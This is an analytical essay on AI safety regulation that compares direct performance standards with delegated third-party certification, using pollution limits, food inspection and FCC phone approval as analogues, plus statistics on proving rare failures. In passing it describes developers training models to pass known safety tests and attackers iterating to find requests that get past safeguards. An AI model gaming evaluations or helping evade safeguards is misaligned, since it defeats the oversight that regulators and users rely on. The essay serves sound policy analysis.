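# Direct performance standards and delegated third-party certification in AI safety regulation

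## What the rule specifies and who checks it

AI safety regulation is the body of law that governments use to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. The field is young and borrows most of its tools from older areas of regulation, such as pollution control, food inspection and the approval of electrical goods. Governments have two main ways to get AI companies to meet a safety target. Under direct enforcement, a public agency decides whether a firm complies and penalizes it if it does not. Under delegated certification, a private body licensed by the government, generally called a certifier, decides whether the firm complies. Recent American AI laws and bills use the term "independent verification organization" (IVO) instead.

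A government has to decide what its rule will specify and who will judge compliance, and settling one of these does not settle the other. A performance standard is a kind of rule, while certification is a way of finding out whether a firm has obeyed a rule of any kind. People often put the choice as "performance standards or certification", which treats the two decisions as one.

### What a rule can specify

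A performance standard sets a result and leaves the method to the firm, while a design standard prescribes the equipment or method. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explain the difference with a water pipe. A performance standard might state the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test for checking whether a sample does. A design standard might require copper of a given gauge and diameter, in which case a manufacturer could not use stainless steel, however well it held up.

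In the 2016 revision of Circular A-119, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells US federal agencies to prefer performance standards, which specify results rather than methods, "where feasible and appropriate". It acknowledges that many standards specify both.

*Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (Carrigan and Harrington, 2015) does credit design standards with clarity, for both the regulator and the firm. But under a design standard, firms settle on the prescribed technology and stop looking for a better one. A performance standard gives them a reason to look, though mostly for cheaper ways of reaching the limit, because a uniform limit offers no reward for beating it. Freedom of method also makes compliance harder to judge. When New Zealand moved from prescriptive building rules toward performance-based ones, builders tried new and cheaper materials,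 and neither they nor the regulators had enough experience to know whether the materials would keep water out. The materials leaked, and several thousand homes and multi-unit buildings were at risk of collapse. The rule aimed at a sensible result, but New Zealand had no dependable way to tell, before people moved in, whether a building would achieve it.

A management-based rule requires a firm to assess its own risks and to write and follow a plan for managing them. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a firm's work they regulate. Management-based rules regulate planning, design standards regulate what the firm does, and performance standards regulate what comes out. Their main example is a 1996 US Department of Agriculture (USDA) regulation on meat processing. It requires each plant to list the hazards at every stage of production, find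 the points where it can control them, set its own limit for each point, monitor those limits, correct any breach and keep records throughout. Coglianese and Lazer think the approach suits industries where firms differ a good deal and regulators have trouble monitoring the output. According to Carrigan and Harrington, its main drawback is that a regulator can hardly tell whether a firm is planning responsibly or only filling in the forms.

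### Who judges compliance

The firm, a private certifier or the state can check compliance. With three kinds of rule, that makes nine combinations, and regulators have tried them all.

| | The firm judges | A private certifier judges | The state judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design standard | US carmakers certify that their own cars have lamps of the required color and position | Private inspectors check construction against a city's building code | City inspectors check construction against the same code |
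| Performance standard | Makers of some electronic devices declare that they meet radio-interference limits | California smog-check stations test cars against emission limits | A federal agency compares each carmaker's average fuel economy with a required figure |
| Management-based rule | Chemical plants certify their own safety procedures every year | Insurers' engineers audit chemical plants' accident-prevention plans, in a federal trial | USDA inspectors review meat plants' hazard plans |

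(Building codes usually contain some performance requirements as well, so the top row concerns the parts that prescribe materials and construction.)

The smog-check cell matters most for the AI debate because it combines a performance standard with private checking, which the slogan leaves out. An emission limit caps the pollution leaving a source, and private garages apply it to cars every day. *Regulation by Third-Party Verification* (McAllister, 2012) describes the same arrangement on a much larger scale in the European Union's carbon market, which then covered more than 11,000 industrial sources in thirty countries. Each source reports its emissions once a year and opens its data to an accredited private verifier it has hired, who judges whether the report is free of material misstatement. The threshold for a material discrepancy is 2 or 5 percent, depending on the type of source. The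 government keeps the power to punish sources that break the rules.

Public agencies also inspect many documents. USDA inspectors may read a meat plant's hazard plan and all its supporting records, and can find the plant in violation if the plan is inadequate, although the plan does not need advance approval. They may also take samples and make their own measurements, so one inspector can check both a management process and a result on the same visit.

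The choice between a "performance standard" and "certification", then, is a choice between two common packages. One combines a numerical limit with a public enforcer, and the other combines a management plan or a broadly worded outcome with a private certifier. When compliance can't be measured with an instrument, skilled people have to judge it, and agencies are short of skilled staff time. Coglianese and Lazer count the help of private certifiers among the attractions of management-based rules for this reason. The pairing is only a tendency, and governments can combine the parts differently. It also makes evidence easy to misread. If private auditors approve a dangerous plant on the strength of its safety plan, their incentives may be at fault, or it may be that nobody, public or private, could have judged the danger from a plan.

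### One phone, from rule to market

Six more terms describe steps between a rule and the sale of a product: standard-setting, testing, certification, accreditation, audit and licensing. Bringing a mobile phone to market in the United States involves all six.

The regulator first sets the standard. A phone transmits radio signals that can interfere with other equipment, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, writes technical requirements that such devices must meet before anyone may import or market them, as the FCC's *Equipment Authorization/ANSI C63* explains. How much interference the public should tolerate is a policy question, and NIST's *Guidance on Federal Conformity Assessment Activities* (2020) leaves such questions, including the acceptable level of risk, to the responsible agency.

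Next, a laboratory tests the phone. In the international vocabulary that Carnahan and Phelps use, testing means determining an object's characteristics by a specified procedure. The laboratory reports its measurements as evidence but does not vouch for the phone.

A 2016 text of the Code of Federal Regulations defined certification as a procedure for giving "written assurance" that a product or process conforms to specified requirements. According to the FCC's *Approval Guide*, the manufacturer registers with the Commission, obtains a code that identifies it as an applicant, and then applies to a private certifier, which the FCC calls a telecommunication certification body. The certifier reviews the test results and grants certification if they show compliance.

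The certifier must then be accredited. The StandardsPortal *Glossary* defines accreditation as a third party's formal statement that a testing, inspection or certification body is competent at its task. According to NIST's *Telecommunications Certification Bodies TCB Application Information*, an organization that wants to certify phones needs one accreditation as a product certifier, under the international standard ISO/IEC 17065, and another for its supporting laboratory, under ISO/IEC 17025.

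To accredit a certifier, the accreditation body carries out something close to an audit, which is an examination of records and procedures against stated criteria. It writes an assessment report and a list of deficiencies, and NIST asks to see both, along with what the certifier did to correct the deficiencies. Audits can also help enforce numerical limits. American fuel producers hire independent accountants to check whether company records support the sulfur and renewable-content figures they report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Because the accountants examine records, not fuel, an audit and a fuel test can produce different results for the same firm.

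A license is permission to do what the law otherwise forbids. NIST distinguishes licensing from certification, and its definition of conformity assessment (the umbrella term for testing, certification and similar activities) excludes mandatory procedures for granting permission to produce or market a good. A product can therefore conform to every requirement and still lack permission. The phone gets both at once, because the certifier's grant also allows it to be sold. The certifier needs permission too. Accreditation attests to its competence, and a government designation then authorizes it to issue grants. In AI proposals, "licensed certifiers" are certifiers with this kind of authorization, which is separate from permission for a product.

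The FCC once made the certification decision itself. It adopted rules for private certifiers in December 1998, according to its *TCB Program Roles and Responsibilities* (2008), and had designated thirteen of them by June 2000. Manufacturers could then apply to either a certifier or the FCC. *Streamlining the Equipment Authorization Procedure* (2000), a law-firm bulletin from that month, says the FCC wanted to speed up approvals and free staff for enforcement. In 2015 the FCC stopped taking applications and began requiring accredited testing laboratories, as CommLawBlog's *FCC Updates Equipment Certification Rules* (2015) reported. The FCC continued to set the technical requirements, and the kind of rule stayed the same after private certifiers took over the certification decision.

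Who judges conformity also varies by device, because the FCC assigns the procedure according to how likely a device is to cause harmful interference and how serious the effects would be. Under an older FCC procedure, the makers of some devices could declare conformity themselves if an accredited laboratory had tested the devices.

### The case for each route

One argument for direct enforcement is that public inspectors take no fee from the firms they inspect and work for officials who answer to voters, whereas private certifiers are usually paid by the firms they judge. McAllister notes that auditors who lacked independence from their clients contributed to the savings and loan crisis and to the collapse of Enron, the energy company whose accounts proved false. In Massachusetts, the private professionals who certify that a hazardous waste site is clean also do much of the cleaning. Delegation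 can also weaken accountability because, as Mendelson points out in *Supervising Outsourcing*, private bodies can make policy implicitly when they verify compliance. If a rule is vague, the certifier decides what counts as safe enough, and the public has no say in that decision.

The argument for delegation begins with the limits of government agencies. McAllister reports that the US Food and Drug Administration inspected 115,000 of 9.1 million imported food shipments in 2006, a little over 1 percent. Many private inspectors already exist, and she suggests that firms may tell them more than government inspectors because they cannot impose fines. *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (2014) adds two cases, fire safety and kosher food, in which private certification proved reliable where political opposition and tight budgets had hindered government regulation. Hadfield and Clark make the fullest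 case for delegation in AI in *Regulatory Markets* (2026). They argue that legislatures and agencies cannot turn legal requirements into technical ones fast enough, and that private regulators competing for clients would invest in testing tools that the public sector is unlikely to build. Government would still choose the outcomes, because they also object to leaving value judgments to industry's own standards bodies.

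Neither case is as strong as its supporters suggest. Public agencies can come to serve the firms they regulate. Carrigan and Harrington cite the Interstate Commerce Commission, which began by protecting farmers and shippers from the railroads but soon saw the railroads' interests as its own. On the other side, the investment that Hadfield and Clark foresee is a prediction, and Clark works at Anthropic, the kind of AI developer that such a scheme would regulate. Timothy Lytton, who wrote *Competitive Third-Party Regulation*, later suggested in The Regulatory Review that the important question may be how to combine private certification with government regulation.

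Whether or not they are combined, direct performance standards and third-party certification both depend on legible safety targets, meaning targets that an outsider can measure, compare with a threshold and attribute to one firm. Arguments about accountability and expertise tend to overlook this. An agency that fines a firm needs a finding that will stand up when the firm disputes it. A government that licenses certifiers needs to be able to tell good certifiers from lenient ones, which will be popular with their clients. This is manageable with phones because the FCC can have a certified phone measured again and compare the result with the limit. Hadfield and Clark would let governments define outcomes either by a metric, such as the frequency of fraudulent transactions that a bank's system approves, or by a principle, such as a "reasonably low" incidence of accidents, and would have governments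 evaluate private regulators against those outcomes. The metric comes with a way of doing the evaluation, but the principle leaves somebody to decide what is reasonable and how to count accidents.

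## What makes a safety target legible

A safety target is legible if none of six complaints against it would succeed. A firm disputing an adverse finding can argue that the rule never defined what it measured, that no clear line separated a pass from a failure, that the measured quantity has little to do with the harm, or that someone else caused the harm. Critics of the agency can add that the result came too late to be useful, or that the firm rigged it.

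### Six requirements

A legible target needs a defined quantity, so that two competent people who measure the same thing get the same answer. "Fairness" is a poor target by this standard. Computer scientists define it in several ways, and some of the definitions can't all hold at once, as Guha, Lawrence and colleagues point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, an essay from the 2023 debate over AI legislation. A law that only required "fair" AI would let whoever checked compliance choose the definition.

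A legible safety target also needs a threshold. Massachusetts requires firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to evaluate "appropriate" technologies and procedures for using less. As *Management-Based Regulation* observes, neither the firm nor the inspector may know what counts as appropriate. An inspector can therefore measure a plant's chemical use exactly and still have no threshold to compare it with.

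A legible safety target also needs a known link to harm. Regulators seldom measure harm directly. They measure a proxy, which is useful only if it changes with the harm. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), law professor Cary Coglianese describes an American rule that medicines come in containers children could not open. Manufacturers met the standard, but adults struggled with the containers too, and many left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to add a requirement that adults be able to open the containers.

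Even an accurate measurement can fail to show whether one firm is responsible for the result. The USDA set limits for *Salmonella* in meat plants, and in 2001 a federal appeals court held that the limits exceeded the department's authority. According to Coglianese and Lazer, the court ruled this way because the test partly measured contamination already on the raw meat when it reached the plant.

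Test results have to arrive early enough for the regulator to act on them. Testing meat for microbes takes time, and a plant sometimes has to ship a perishable product before the results come back. A late finding is still useful when violations cause small, repeated damage, because the agency can penalize the firm and prevent the next violation. If the damage is large and permanent, a late finding only helps assign blame.

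Finally, the measurement must resist manipulation. Volkswagen evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years, although the limits were numerical and the pollutant was well understood. The usual defense is a back-check, in which a second party repeats the measurement to see whether the first party was truthful. A back-check works best if the firm can't predict when and how it will happen.

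### Two targets compared

Burning coal releases sulfur dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs and causes acid rain. A limit on how much of it a chimney can emit is about as legible as a safety target gets. A rule that an AI model must not help anyone cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, is at the other extreme.

| Requirement | Sulfur dioxide from a chimney | A model will not help cause a catastrophe |
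|---|---|---|
| Defined quantity | The mass of a known gas | "Help" has no unit and depends on what the person could have done without the model |
| Threshold | Pounds per hour, or per unit of energy | Presumably close to zero, which is very hard to confirm by testing |
| Known link to harm | Well established for both lungs and acid rain | Uncertain, because a useful answer is only one of many steps toward an attack |
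| Attribution to one firm | The chimney has an owner | An attacker may draw on several models, textbooks and other people |
| Result in time to act | Instruments in the chimney give readings while the plant runs | The harm shows itself only when the catastrophe happens, and earlier tests measure a proxy |
| Resistance to manipulation | A firm can tamper with its instruments, but an inspector can measure the gas again | A developer can train the model to pass a known test, and attackers look for whatever the test missed |

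Chimney emissions are a legible target partly because the regulator measures them at the top of the chimney, before the gas mixes with emissions from other plants. Acid rain in a lake comes from many power plants at once, so nobody could fine one of them based on the lake water. The regulator therefore measures a contributor to the harm rather than the harm itself, which is acceptable because scientists understand the connection.

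The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* includes this distinction in its classification of rules. A rule can require a means or an end, and it can address either one contributor to a problem or the whole problem. The sulfur limit requires an end for one contributor, and The Regulatory Review's *A System for Effective Rule Design* calls such rules "performance-based". The catastrophe rule requires an end for the whole problem. A regulator who wants a performance standard for AI would therefore do better to look for something measurable upstream of the catastrophe, equivalent to the chimney in the sulfur case.

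The search becomes difficult at the first row of the table. In 2023 a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked students without scientific training to test whether chatbots could help them cause a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had suggested four candidate pathogens and explained how to generate them. Guha and colleagues replied that browsing Wikipedia turned up substantially similar pointers. The two sides could have agreed on what the chatbots said and still disagreed about whether they had helped, because one side counted all the information supplied and the other counted only what the students could not have found in a library. Models have become far more capable since, so the 2023 answers are a poor guide to the present risk, but anyone who designs such a test still has to decide what to compare the model with.

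### Which kind of rule suits which problem

Coglianese and Lazer offer a way to choose a rule when the target isn't legible. They begin with an imaginary government for which research, monitoring and enforcement cost nothing. Any kind of rule would serve it equally well, since it could write a perfect design standard for every firm or a perfect limit for every output. For real governments the choice depends on two things. One is how much it costs to assess a firm's results, or a proxy closely correlated with them. The other is how similar the firms are, both to one another and over time. Their argument gives four cases:

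| | Firms are alike and their technology is stable | Firms differ, or their technology changes quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Results are cheap to assess | Either a performance standard or a design standard can work, and the performance standard will generally cost firms less | Performance standard |
| Results are costly to assess | Design standard | Management-based rule |

In the bottom right-hand case, the agency can't check the result, and it can't prescribe equipment because no single prescription would suit every firm. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote its rule for fruit juice, it noted that no two processors shared the same ingredients, techniques or facilities, even when their products were comparable. Chemical plants are even harder to regulate, because no laboratory test can show that a plant handles its chemicals safely, and serious accidents are rare. But firms know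 their own operations, and a management-based rule requires them to use that knowledge.

This is largely an argument by elimination. It explains why the other two kinds of rule do badly in that case, but doesn't show that a management-based rule does well. Coglianese and Lazer claim only a strong theoretical justification, and add that firms probably won't carry out costly plans unless the government can check both the planning and what follows from it.

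Food safety regulators at first struggled to judge companies' plans. FDA inspectors visited fish processors once a year and examined a single product line. About half the time the line was not running, so they could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors' plans still did not comply. The USDA kept inspectors permanently at meat plants, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they might need five more years to review all the plans in their districts. Under a management-based rule, the regulator doesn't have to measure the result, but somebody still has to judge the plan, which can be just as hard.

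Firms also have a reason not to search for hazards, which Coglianese and Lazer illustrate with a calculation. Suppose a firm sees a 10 percent chance that a review of its operations will uncover a saving of $1 million. The review is worth $100,000 to the firm, which will go ahead if it costs less than that. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the review will uncover a hazard that the regulator makes the firm spend $2 million to fix, the expected value drops to minus $100,000, and the firm is better off skipping the review. The rule therefore has to require firms to search for hazards as well as fix the ones they find, and the regulator has to be able to tell a serious search from a token one. This is hardest where the firm's expertise is most valuable, because a hazard that only the firm could discover is also one that it can easily leave out of the plan.

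### Where AI falls

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) conclude that no uniform design standard or performance test could cover AI as a whole. AI products range from skin-cancer detectors to general-purpose language models, developers build and train them in different ways, and the products keep changing. One MIT repository lists more than 1,000 risks. The outputs of concern are often too numerous or too hard to define, or are practically impossible for an outside regulator to monitor. Coglianese and Crum would instead have firms document each system's purpose, identify how it could fail and keep revising their safeguards. They compare this approach to a leash, which is flexible but has to be held, rather than a fixed guardrail. A regulator could also require outside audits and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave.

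Coglianese and Crum allow exceptions. An AI-assisted braking system in a car can reasonably face the same test as any other braking system. A law might also specify how a chatbot responds when a user asks for instructions for self-harm, for example by giving the number of a crisis line. These exceptions matter more than Coglianese and Crum suggest. They show that legibility depends on the target, and that one model could face a measurable limit on one kind of behavior and a planning requirement for another. The USDA similarly sets limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* in addition to requiring hazard plans.

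The claim that AI firms are too different for uniform rules is also weaker for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These few companies build broadly similar products by similar methods. Their technology changes quickly, which is enough to put them in the right-hand column, but some of their practices may be stable enough for a design standard. One plausible candidate is how a company protects its model files from theft.

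A more serious objection is that the evidence Coglianese and Crum cite for management-based rules concerns harms common enough to count. One study found less toxic air pollution in states with planning laws, and another found fewer foodborne illnesses after hazard-planning requirements came in. Researchers could check afterwards whether the planning had helped, which nobody can do for catastrophes that have never happened. A careful AI developer and a careless one might have identical records for years, and the success of planning rules for food is weak evidence that such rules would make AI developers careful.

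Coglianese and Crum accept that firms may merely "go through the motions", and they rely on auditors to prevent it. But an auditor needs something to judge a firm's safety plan against. Coglianese and Crum discuss a self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing a street in Arizona at night in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to identify her correctly. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. That may be right, but it is much easier to name the missing test after the accident than to pick it out beforehand from all the tests a company has not run.

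### What measurement does to the unmeasured part

A legible target has its own risks. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, argues that enthusiasm for performance standards rests mostly on theory, with little research evidence about how well they work. He finds them especially prone to fail when regulators can't adequately define, measure or monitor performance. But he also thinks firms can meet a perfectly measurable standard in ways that defeat its purpose, which he compares to teaching to the test. He grants that every kind of rule can go wrong like this. Performance standards may be worse because they concentrate attention on a narrow goal. Accurate measurement can settle whether a firm complied, but people will still disagree about where the limit should be. Both businesses and environmental groups, for example, have gone to court over the EPA's emission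 limits.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a well-known economic explanation for teaching to the test. It models a worker whose job has several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing in favor of the basic skills on the test. In the model, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for any other task that competes with it for the worker's attention. Sometimes the best contract is a flat wage, even though the employer has a good, objective measure of part of the job.

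Suppose a company's safety team has 40 hours a week to split between preparing the company's AI model for a published safety test and searching for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. On either job, the first 20 hours prevent 10 accidents a year, the next 20 prevent 4 more, and another 20 would prevent only 2 more. Without a fine for failing the test, the team divides its time equally and prevents 20 accidents. Then a regulator introduces a heavy fine, and the team spends all 40 hours on the test and prevents 14. By the regulator's measure, safety has improved from 10 accidents prevented to 14, but the true total has fallen from 20 to 14. If the fine also leads the company to pay for 20 extra hours of test preparation, the total rises to 16, which is still lower than it was without the fine.

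The result depends on the two jobs competing for the same hours. A power company can buy a filter for its chimney without taking anyone off other safety work, so a strict sulfur limit leads to little neglect of other duties. But if an AI developer has only a few people who are good at finding dangerous behavior, the jobs do compete for their time. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, who gets strong rewards, and the remaining tasks to another, who doesn't. For an AI developer, that might mean a separate team, with its own protected budget, for the work that tests don't measure. A planning rule could require this, although the regulator would then have to check that the team was doing something useful.

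### Proving that a failure is rare

Thresholds for dangerous failures tend to be very low, and it takes a surprising amount of testing to show that a system meets them. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and that the trials are independent of one another. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

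(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so the bound is *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 trials if one fails.

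The test can also reject systems that meet the limit. If the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 trials, a system that averages 1 in 30,000 is three times better than required. Yet it has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials, so a regulator who allowed no failures would probably reject it. To pass reliably, a firm needs a system with a failure rate far below the limit, or it has to pay for a much longer test that allows some failures.

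For some hazards, there will never be enough trials to estimate the risk precisely. If a trial is one year in the life of a chemical plant, thirty years without a serious accident show only that the plant's annual risk is below about 1 in 10. A regulator could get a tighter bound by pooling plants. The federal accident-prevention rule that Coglianese and Lazer describe covered more than 15,000 facilities, and if none of them had a serious accident in a year, the bound would be about 1 in 5,000. But that bound is on the average risk across very different plants, so it doesn't show how safe any one firm is, and a dangerous plant could easily go unnoticed.

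AI looks more promising because a developer can put 30,000 questions to a model cheaply, but the rule of three describes real use only if the trials are a random sample of it. Early American tests of car airbags used dummies the size of an average man. *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) recounts that the airbags deployed at speeds meant for someone of that size and put children and smaller adults at additional risk. More crash tests with the same dummy would not have revealed this. Suppose that 1 percent of a model's real use is of a kind the test leaves out, and that the model fails a tenth of the time there. Its failure rate in real use is then at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the bound that 30,000 trials without a failure seemed to support. The trials must also be independent. If the 30,000 questions are really 300 questions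 with a hundred rewordings each, the evidence may be worth little more than 300 trials, and the bound is closer to 1 in 100.

Clean runs on randomly chosen requests provide almost no information about how well a model's safeguards will withstand an adversary. Suppose that exactly 1 in 10,000 possible requests gets past the safeguards. Someone who tries requests at random has a 95 percent chance of getting through within 30,000 attempts, and a computer can make those attempts automatically. Real attackers, rather than trying at random, study what nearly worked and adjust it. Once they find a request that works, they can repeat it or pass it on. The safeguards may then fail on nearly 100 percent of their requests while failing on almost none from ordinary users. A regulator would therefore want to know how much skill, time and money it takes to find a way through.

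## How pollution limits work when government enforces them

American regulators have enforced numerical limits on industrial air pollution for half a century. Section 111 of the Clean Air Act, which Congress passed in 1970, applies to many kinds of new industrial plants. The Acid Rain Program, which Congress added in 1990, limits sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from power plants. The government enforces both directly, and together they include every step from setting a limit to collecting a fine.

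### Setting a limit without knowing the safe level

Under Section 111 (*Standards of performance for new stationary sources* in the U.S. Code), the EPA can limit a plant's emissions without finding out how much of a pollutant people can safely breathe. The agency starts by listing a category of plants that it judges to contribute significantly to dangerous air pollution. It then identifies the best system for reducing emissions that has been "adequately demonstrated", taking into account cost, energy use and side effects on health and the environment. The limit is the emissions level a plant could achieve with that system.

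Suppose a new type of boiler would emit 3 pounds of a pollutant for every million Btu (British thermal units, a measure of heat) of fuel it burns. If several plants already run a filter that removes 90 percent of the pollutant at a reasonable cost, the EPA can set the limit at 0.3 pounds. The law generally forbids the EPA to require the filter itself, so a firm that gets down to 0.3 pounds by burning cleaner fuel also complies.

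The EPA therefore has to judge that the pollution is dangerous, but it doesn't have to determine what level would be safe. This is a useful precedent for AI, where nobody knows how rare dangerous failures have to be to be acceptable. A regulator could start from the failure rate that the best-protected models achieve on a test, provided the test measured something that mattered.

A plant can comply with a limit of this kind and still make people ill if the best demonstrated filter leaves too much pollution. A firm also has a reason to keep quiet about a better filter, because if it shows that the filter works, the EPA may require the same performance from every new plant. The company selling the filter has the opposite incentive. Congress provided some ways to keep limits up to date. The EPA must review each limit at least every eight years, unless it finds a review unnecessary, and must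 consider any deeper reductions than the limit requires that plants are achieving in practice. A state governor can also apply for a stricter limit by showing that a better technology has been adequately demonstrated. A firm that wants to try an unproven system can get a temporary waiver, which lasts no more than seven years from the grant or four years from the start of operation, whichever ends sooner.

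People also disagree about what counts as demonstrated. Opponents of the Biden administration's 2024 limits on carbon dioxide from power plants argued that the technology behind the limits had not been demonstrated, as E&E News reported in *EPA's power plant repeal could leave some rules in place*. The Trump administration moved to repeal the limits. Under Section 111, regulators have to judge what existing equipment can do rather than what dose is medically safe. That is usually easier, but firms still have plenty of reason to dispute the answer.

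Section 111 includes a rough test for whether a target is legible. The EPA may set a design standard, which prescribes equipment or working practices, if it finds a performance standard infeasible. The law allows that finding in two situations. One is where the pollutant can't be sent through a pipe or chimney built to emit or capture it, as with dust blowing off an open pile of coal. The other is where measurement is impracticable for technological or economic reasons. Even then, a firm may use a different method if it proves that the method cuts emissions at least as much, and the EPA must switch to a performance standard once one becomes feasible.

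Inspectors often had no direct measurement of emissions, even where the law set a numerical limit. *When is Command-and-Control Efficient?* (Grossman and Cole, 1999) quotes an argument that the technology on which such limits were based "has been itself the monitoring device". An inspector who found the approved equipment installed and working could assume that it was controlling emissions. Inspectors who relied on this assumption were enforcing a performance standard almost as if it were a design standard.

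### Pollution per unit of fuel, per unit of electricity and in total

Regulators use the term "output-based" in two senses. In the looser sense, it covers any limit on the pollution a plant puts out, including every chimney limit. Keohane (2000), in *Evaluating Instruments of Environmental Policy*, contrasts such limits with rules about what goes into the plant, such as the sulfur in its coal. He expects input rules to be easier to administer, because tracking coal deliveries is simpler than measuring gas in a chimney. But input rules give a power company no credit for cleaning the gas after burning the coal, which may be the cheaper way to cut pollution.

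In the stricter sense, an output-based limit is stated per unit of useful product, such as pounds of pollutant per megawatt-hour of electricity. A limit per million Btu of fuel doesn't qualify, even if the regulator measures it in the same chimney with the same instrument. To convert one into the other, the regulator needs the plant's heat rate, which is the amount of fuel energy it burns to generate a megawatt-hour:

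pounds per MWh = pounds per million Btu × million Btu per MWh

A megawatt-hour of electricity contains about 3.4 million Btu, so a plant with a heat rate of 10 million Btu per megawatt-hour turns about 34 percent of its fuel energy into electricity. A plant with a heat rate of 7 million turns about 49 percent.

| | Less efficient plant | More efficient plant |
|---|---|---|
| Heat rate | 10 million Btu per MWh | 7 million Btu per MWh |
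| Pollution per MWh under a limit of 0.15 lb per million Btu | 1.5 lb | 1.05 lb |
| Pollution per million Btu allowed by a limit of 1.5 lb per MWh | 0.15 lb | 0.21 lb |

Under the fuel-based limit, the efficient plant has to clean its exhaust as thoroughly as the other plant, although it pollutes 30 percent less for the same electricity. Under the limit per megawatt-hour, burning less fuel counts toward compliance. A power company can then comply by installing a better filter, wasting less heat, or both, and will presumably choose whatever costs least.

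Neither limit caps total pollution. A plant that emits 1.5 pounds per megawatt-hour and generates a million megawatt-hours a year releases 750 tons. If it generates twice as much, it releases 1,500 tons and still complies. Reilly (2026), in *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*, reports that nitrogen oxide emissions from the Hunter coal plant in Utah rose 78 percent in 2025, from about 4,500 tons to more than 8,000. The owner said the plant had generated much more electricity and was still within every limit that applied to it. Nationally, nitrogen oxide emissions from coal plants rose about 12 percent that year while coal generation rose 13 percent, so total emissions increased even though the average plant was no dirtier per megawatt-hour.

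A cap limits total emissions. Under the Acid Rain Program, each power plant must hold an allowance for every ton of sulfur dioxide it emits in a year, and Congress fixed the number of allowances issued. For many of the larger and dirtier generating units, the U.S. Code bases the yearly tonnage from 2000 onward on the unit's past fuel use multiplied by 1.2 pounds per million Btu. A unit that used to burn 50 trillion Btu of fuel a year would get allowances for 60 million pounds, or 30,000 tons. If it now burns twice as much fuel, it still gets 30,000 tons and has to clean its exhaust more thoroughly or buy allowances from others.

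Plants can trade permits, which lets those with the lowest costs make most of the cuts. In an example from Weisbach's *Regulatory Trading*, two plants emit 100 units each and the government wants to halve the total. It doesn't know their costs, so it allows each plant 50 units. The plant that can cut cheaply goes down to 25 and sells its spare permits to the other, which emits 75. Total emissions are the same as if each had cut to 50, but the plants spend less overall. Weisbach lists reliable measurement among the conditions for such a market, since plants can't sensibly trade emissions that nobody has measured. He also warns of "hot spots", where trading concentrates pollution around the plants that buy permits, and the people living nearby get none of the benefit.

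A cap also depends on someone choosing a good limit on total pollution. Aldy (2020), in *Evaluating Regulatory Performance*, notes that the EPA cannot change the sulfur dioxide cap that Congress wrote into law, and cites research finding that stricter caps could have made the public significantly better off. Under section 111, by contrast, the EPA can tighten its limits as technology improves.

### From the chimney to the penalty

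The Acid Rain Program requires power companies to install a continuous emission monitoring system on each generating unit, though units that share a chimney can share a monitor. The monitors measure the concentration of sulfur dioxide in the exhaust gas and how much gas flows up the chimney. Multiplying the two gives the mass of sulfur dioxide emitted, so nobody has to estimate it from the type of coal or an annual visit. The company runs the monitors itself and must check the quality of their data.

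Companies could easily abuse this arrangement if a broken monitor meant no recorded pollution. Under the U.S. Code, the EPA must therefore treat a unit with missing data as though its pollution controls had been off the whole time, unless the owner can supply satisfactory information about what it emitted. This keeps a company from saving money by unplugging the monitor and gives it a good reason to repair a broken one. The rule can also make official figures overstate pollution, which is a problem for anyone studying air quality. Reported sulfur dioxide from the Limestone plant in Texas nearly quadrupled in 2025, to about 17,000 tons, and its owner told Reilly that a monitor had broken down and the substituted data exceeded what the plant had really emitted.

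Each plant also names a designated representative, who is responsible for its compliance. According to EPA's *Acid Rain Program Annual Reconciliation Fact Sheet*, the representative must make sure that the monitors work and that the plant has accounted for all its emissions and holds enough allowances to cover them. After each year ends, the EPA compares emissions with allowances. It also publishes plant-level data in a public database, which EPA's *Latest Emission Comparisons & Pollution Controls* describes.

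A plant that emits more than its allowances cover owes a penalty for every excess ton. Congress set the penalty at $2,000 in 1990 and linked it to inflation, and EPA (2025) put it at $5,053 for 2025 and $5,200 for 2026. The money is due "without demand", so the agency doesn't have to open a case or negotiate an amount. Paying doesn't excuse the excess, which the plant must also make up, normally in the following year. A plant that exceeded its allowances by 1,000 tons in 2026 would owe $5.2 million and lose 1,000 tons of future allowances. Each excess ton also counts as a separate violation of the Clean Air Act, for which the government can seek further penalties.

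Most of the enforcement happens before anyone breaks the rule, because the company knows what it has emitted, what it will owe and that the EPA has the same figures. An agency can run such a system with a small staff, but only because the difficult questions are settled before the year begins: what to count, how to count it and what to do when data are missing.

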